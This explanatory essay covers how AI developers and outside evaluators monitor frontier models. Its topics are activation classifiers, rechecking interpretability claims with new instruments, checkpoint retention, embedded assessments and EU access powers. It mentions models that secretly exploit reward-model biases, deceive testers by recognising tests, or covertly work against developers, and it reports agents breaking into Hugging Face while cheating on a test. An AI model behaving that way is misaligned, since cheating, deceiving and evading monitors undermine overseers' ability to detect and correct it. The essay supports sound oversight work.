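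OpenAI also uses classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When a classifier detects a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the violation looks critical, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

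In this arrangement, an activation classifier flags cases, and investigators use the text and actions to decide what happens next. A fair number of false alarms is acceptable, because the investigators will dismiss most of them. But they never look at a case that the classifier misses, so the whole system can't detect a larger share of cases than the classifier does.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts more emphasis on other evidence. The company says it can't yet rely fully on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, the sealed environments where it runs its models. It describes monitoring in terms of what a monitor can detect from a model's reasoning and actions. Both companies use internal evidence, Anthropic mostly to explain incidents and OpenAI to raise alarms, but in these documents neither bases its overall judgement of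 risk on finding no sign of a problem in a model's internals.

### When a new instrument arrives

Suppose an auditor had applied the logit lens to the model that secretly exploits the biases of reward models, and had reported that the lens did not return "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's replies. Gurnee and colleagues later found both words at those positions with the Jacobian lens. The auditor's report would still be true, but if the auditor had claimed that the model did not represent rewards at those positions, there would now be good reason to withdraw the claim.

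Other kinds of statement fare differently:

| Old statement | What to do when a new instrument arrives |
|---|---|
| Instrument A did not report X on these inputs | Keep it |
| X can be decoded at this layer | Keep it, but check whether X is the right name |
| Removing this direction changed the output | Keep it |
| The model relies only on this direction | Look for other pathways with the new instrument |
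| The model does not represent X | Narrow it to what instrument A did not report |

The second row matters because a sound measurement can have a misleading label. For example, Cammarata's neuron responds to both cats and cars, and he disputes only what researchers took it to represent.

Error rates can change too. Suppose a probe flagged 20 of 1,000 transcripts that researchers believed were honest, which gave a false alarm rate of 2%. If a new instrument and further checks show that 10 of those 20 were deceptive and all the other transcripts were honest, the false alarm rate was about 1%. If the deceptive transcripts are instead among the 980 that the probe passed, its detection rate was lower than the researchers thought. In either case, researchers need to redo the calculation for every clean reading that relied on the old figures.

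This rechecking requires the developer to have kept the old checkpoint and the exact transcripts. The overseer can then feed the recorded tokens back through the old weights, which reproduces essentially the same activations, and examine them with a new instrument. Rerunning a prompt on the current model tests a different model, and even the old one might write a different answer the second time.

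Developers could store the activations instead, but this takes far more space. Take a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation, at two bytes per number:

60 × 8,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1 megabyte per token

A 10,000-token transcript takes up about 40 kilobytes as text, but its activations would fill almost 10 gigabytes. A copy of a trillion-weight model would fill about 2,000 gigabytes, as much as the activations from about 200 such transcripts. An overseer who has the weights can recompute any activation and also run swaps and ablations, which stored activations don't allow.

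According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts in a tamper-proof way, for example in accounts where nobody can overwrite a file, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident. Investigators who want to apply a new interpretability tool would also need the checkpoint that produced each transcript, which this recommendation doesn't cover. That checkpoint may well be an intermediate one, because problems can start before training ends. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

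Each stored checkpoint is another copy of the model that a thief could take, so a developer could reasonably keep only the released checkpoints and those behind a published claim or a known incident. It should also keep the old instruments and the model organisms used to measure their detection rates. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new result differs because the instrument is better or because the test was easier.

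### Who can repeat a reading?

Anyone with suitable hardware can check claims about an open model's internals. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, trained NLAs for popular open models and an interface on Neuronpedia. They also mention that Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method, so at least the basic idea isn't specific to one company.

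These releases let Lek and colleagues measure how often the released NLAs produce unsupported claims, and let Denamganaï test how well the reconstructor detects a false one, without asking Anthropic for anything. But they worked with small open models, so their error rates may not apply to the NLA for Opus 4.6. The public can't run that NLA or inspect the activations it reads.

With closed models, outsiders must therefore either trust the developer's readings or get access to the weights. Casper and colleagues argued for access in a 2024 paper. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Apollo Research's summary of that paper, holds that rigorous evaluation of the most dangerous systems probably requires white-box techniques, and that evaluators from universities, industry, governments and nonprofits should be able to use them. Apollo Research (2026) made the case again in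 May. A model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could look harmless in every test, so an evaluator who can only send prompts may learn little from good behaviour.

The auditing games somewhat weaken this argument. White-box tools have not clearly outperformed good questioning, even on secretive models, so an auditor with access to activations may not find many more flaws. The case for access is stronger when the auditor needs to intervene on the model or check a developer's existing claims. For example, an auditor who wanted to run the control missing from the blackmail experiment would need to remove unrelated directions from the model's activations, which can't be done by prompting.

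Developers mainly object that outside access could let someone steal a model's weights and remove its safeguards. Apollo accepts that this concern is serious, but argues that cybersecurity and other industries have solved similar problems. Evaluators could work in a secure room, or use privacy-preserving software that runs their algorithms on a model's internals without letting them copy anything.

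In the second arrangement, the evaluators have to trust the developer to load the right model. A hash published with the original claim would help, as long as the software can confirm that the loaded weights match it. Evaluators would also need to choose the inputs themselves, because a developer could leave out the ones that trigger an instrument's alarm.

### What embedded evaluators can inspect

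In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. That could be more than enough to repeat a reading of a model's internals, since some Anthropic employees read and alter activations in their jobs. But many employees don't, so it's unclear whether the evaluators would be able to.

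Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

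A six-person METR team has also received employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes this but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own evaluations, so some things will go unreviewed. This is another reason for the team's findings to state what it did and did not review.

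OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the passages of OpenAI's announcement that thezvi quotes, and an account by one assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

| Assessor | What it assesses | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour |
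| Goodfire | Training runs | Model internals, using its own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints it can sample from, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, transcripts, safety case documents |

Only Goodfire's row mentions model internals. Access to a checkpoint can mean only permission to send it prompts, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access to intermediate checkpoints this way. That would be black-box access to a model the public can't reach, which is valuable but not enough to repeat a reading of its internals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can use some of their own tools on the available models, but these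 may or may not include tools that read activations.

Goodfire is in the best position to check claims about internals, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It also plans to publish some of those findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. Good contract work might make the models safer, but the public would still have no independent way to know whether a particular published reading was right.

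The agreements also limit what assessors can publish. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

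Outsiders couldn't reproduce a claim about internals if the layer, the threshold or the word list were redacted. The assessors have negotiated a partial remedy. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that being able to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work is an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. An outside assessor should include this information in a scoped claim, since readers otherwise can't tell whether the assessor looked and found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

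Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" to internal systems that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots. For instance, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI might know that an instrument had failed at a layer nobody wrote about.

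OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and describes the six-week pilot, due to start in early December, as a first step towards a fuller assessment in 2027. Assessors should still be able to use the pilots to establish some things that outsiders couldn't check before. But OpenAI decides on every request for more access and isn't obliged to approve any of them.

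### What the European Commission can demand

EU law puts the European Commission in a stronger position. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to determine whether it complies with the Act, if the developer's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

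The article doesn't mention weights or activations. "Further appropriate technical means" could include them, but a developer might dispute that. Source code would be a poor substitute, because almost everything a model has learned is in its weights. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what this means in practice.

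The Commission's experts could use these powers to repeat a developer's reading instead of relying on the developer's account of it. They would have to request the weights of a specific checkpoint, the transcripts and the instrument, and the developer would need to have kept all three.
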